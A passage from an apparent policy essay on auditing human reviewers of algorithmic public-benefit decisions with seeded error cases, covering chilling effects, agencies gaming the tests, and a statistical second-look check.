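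Individual scores could also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can have a chilling effect and cites Polish employment offices, where a trainer told staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

Agencies will prepare for the tests, and some preparation is welcome. If reviewers open the payslips because any case might be a seeded one, the test has improved the oversight. Preparation is harmful when it lasts only as long as the test or helps staff recognize the test. A manager might assign the best reviewers or cut the caseload for the test month. Reviewers might notice that seeded claimants have no earlier history with the agency.

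Spreading the 100 cases over a quarter makes a temporary effort harder to sustain, and building them from closed cases gives them a plausible history. The regulator should also give the audit office a hash of the case list beforehand, so that neither side can later drop awkward cases from the count.

The second look at 750 approved decisions checks whether the seeded errors were a fair test. If 2.5 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors, about 1.5 percent of the decisions they approve are wrong, and the second look should find around 11. If it finds 30, the reviewers probably missed a far larger share of the real errors than of the seeded ones, either because the seeded errors were too easy or because somebody had learned to spot them.
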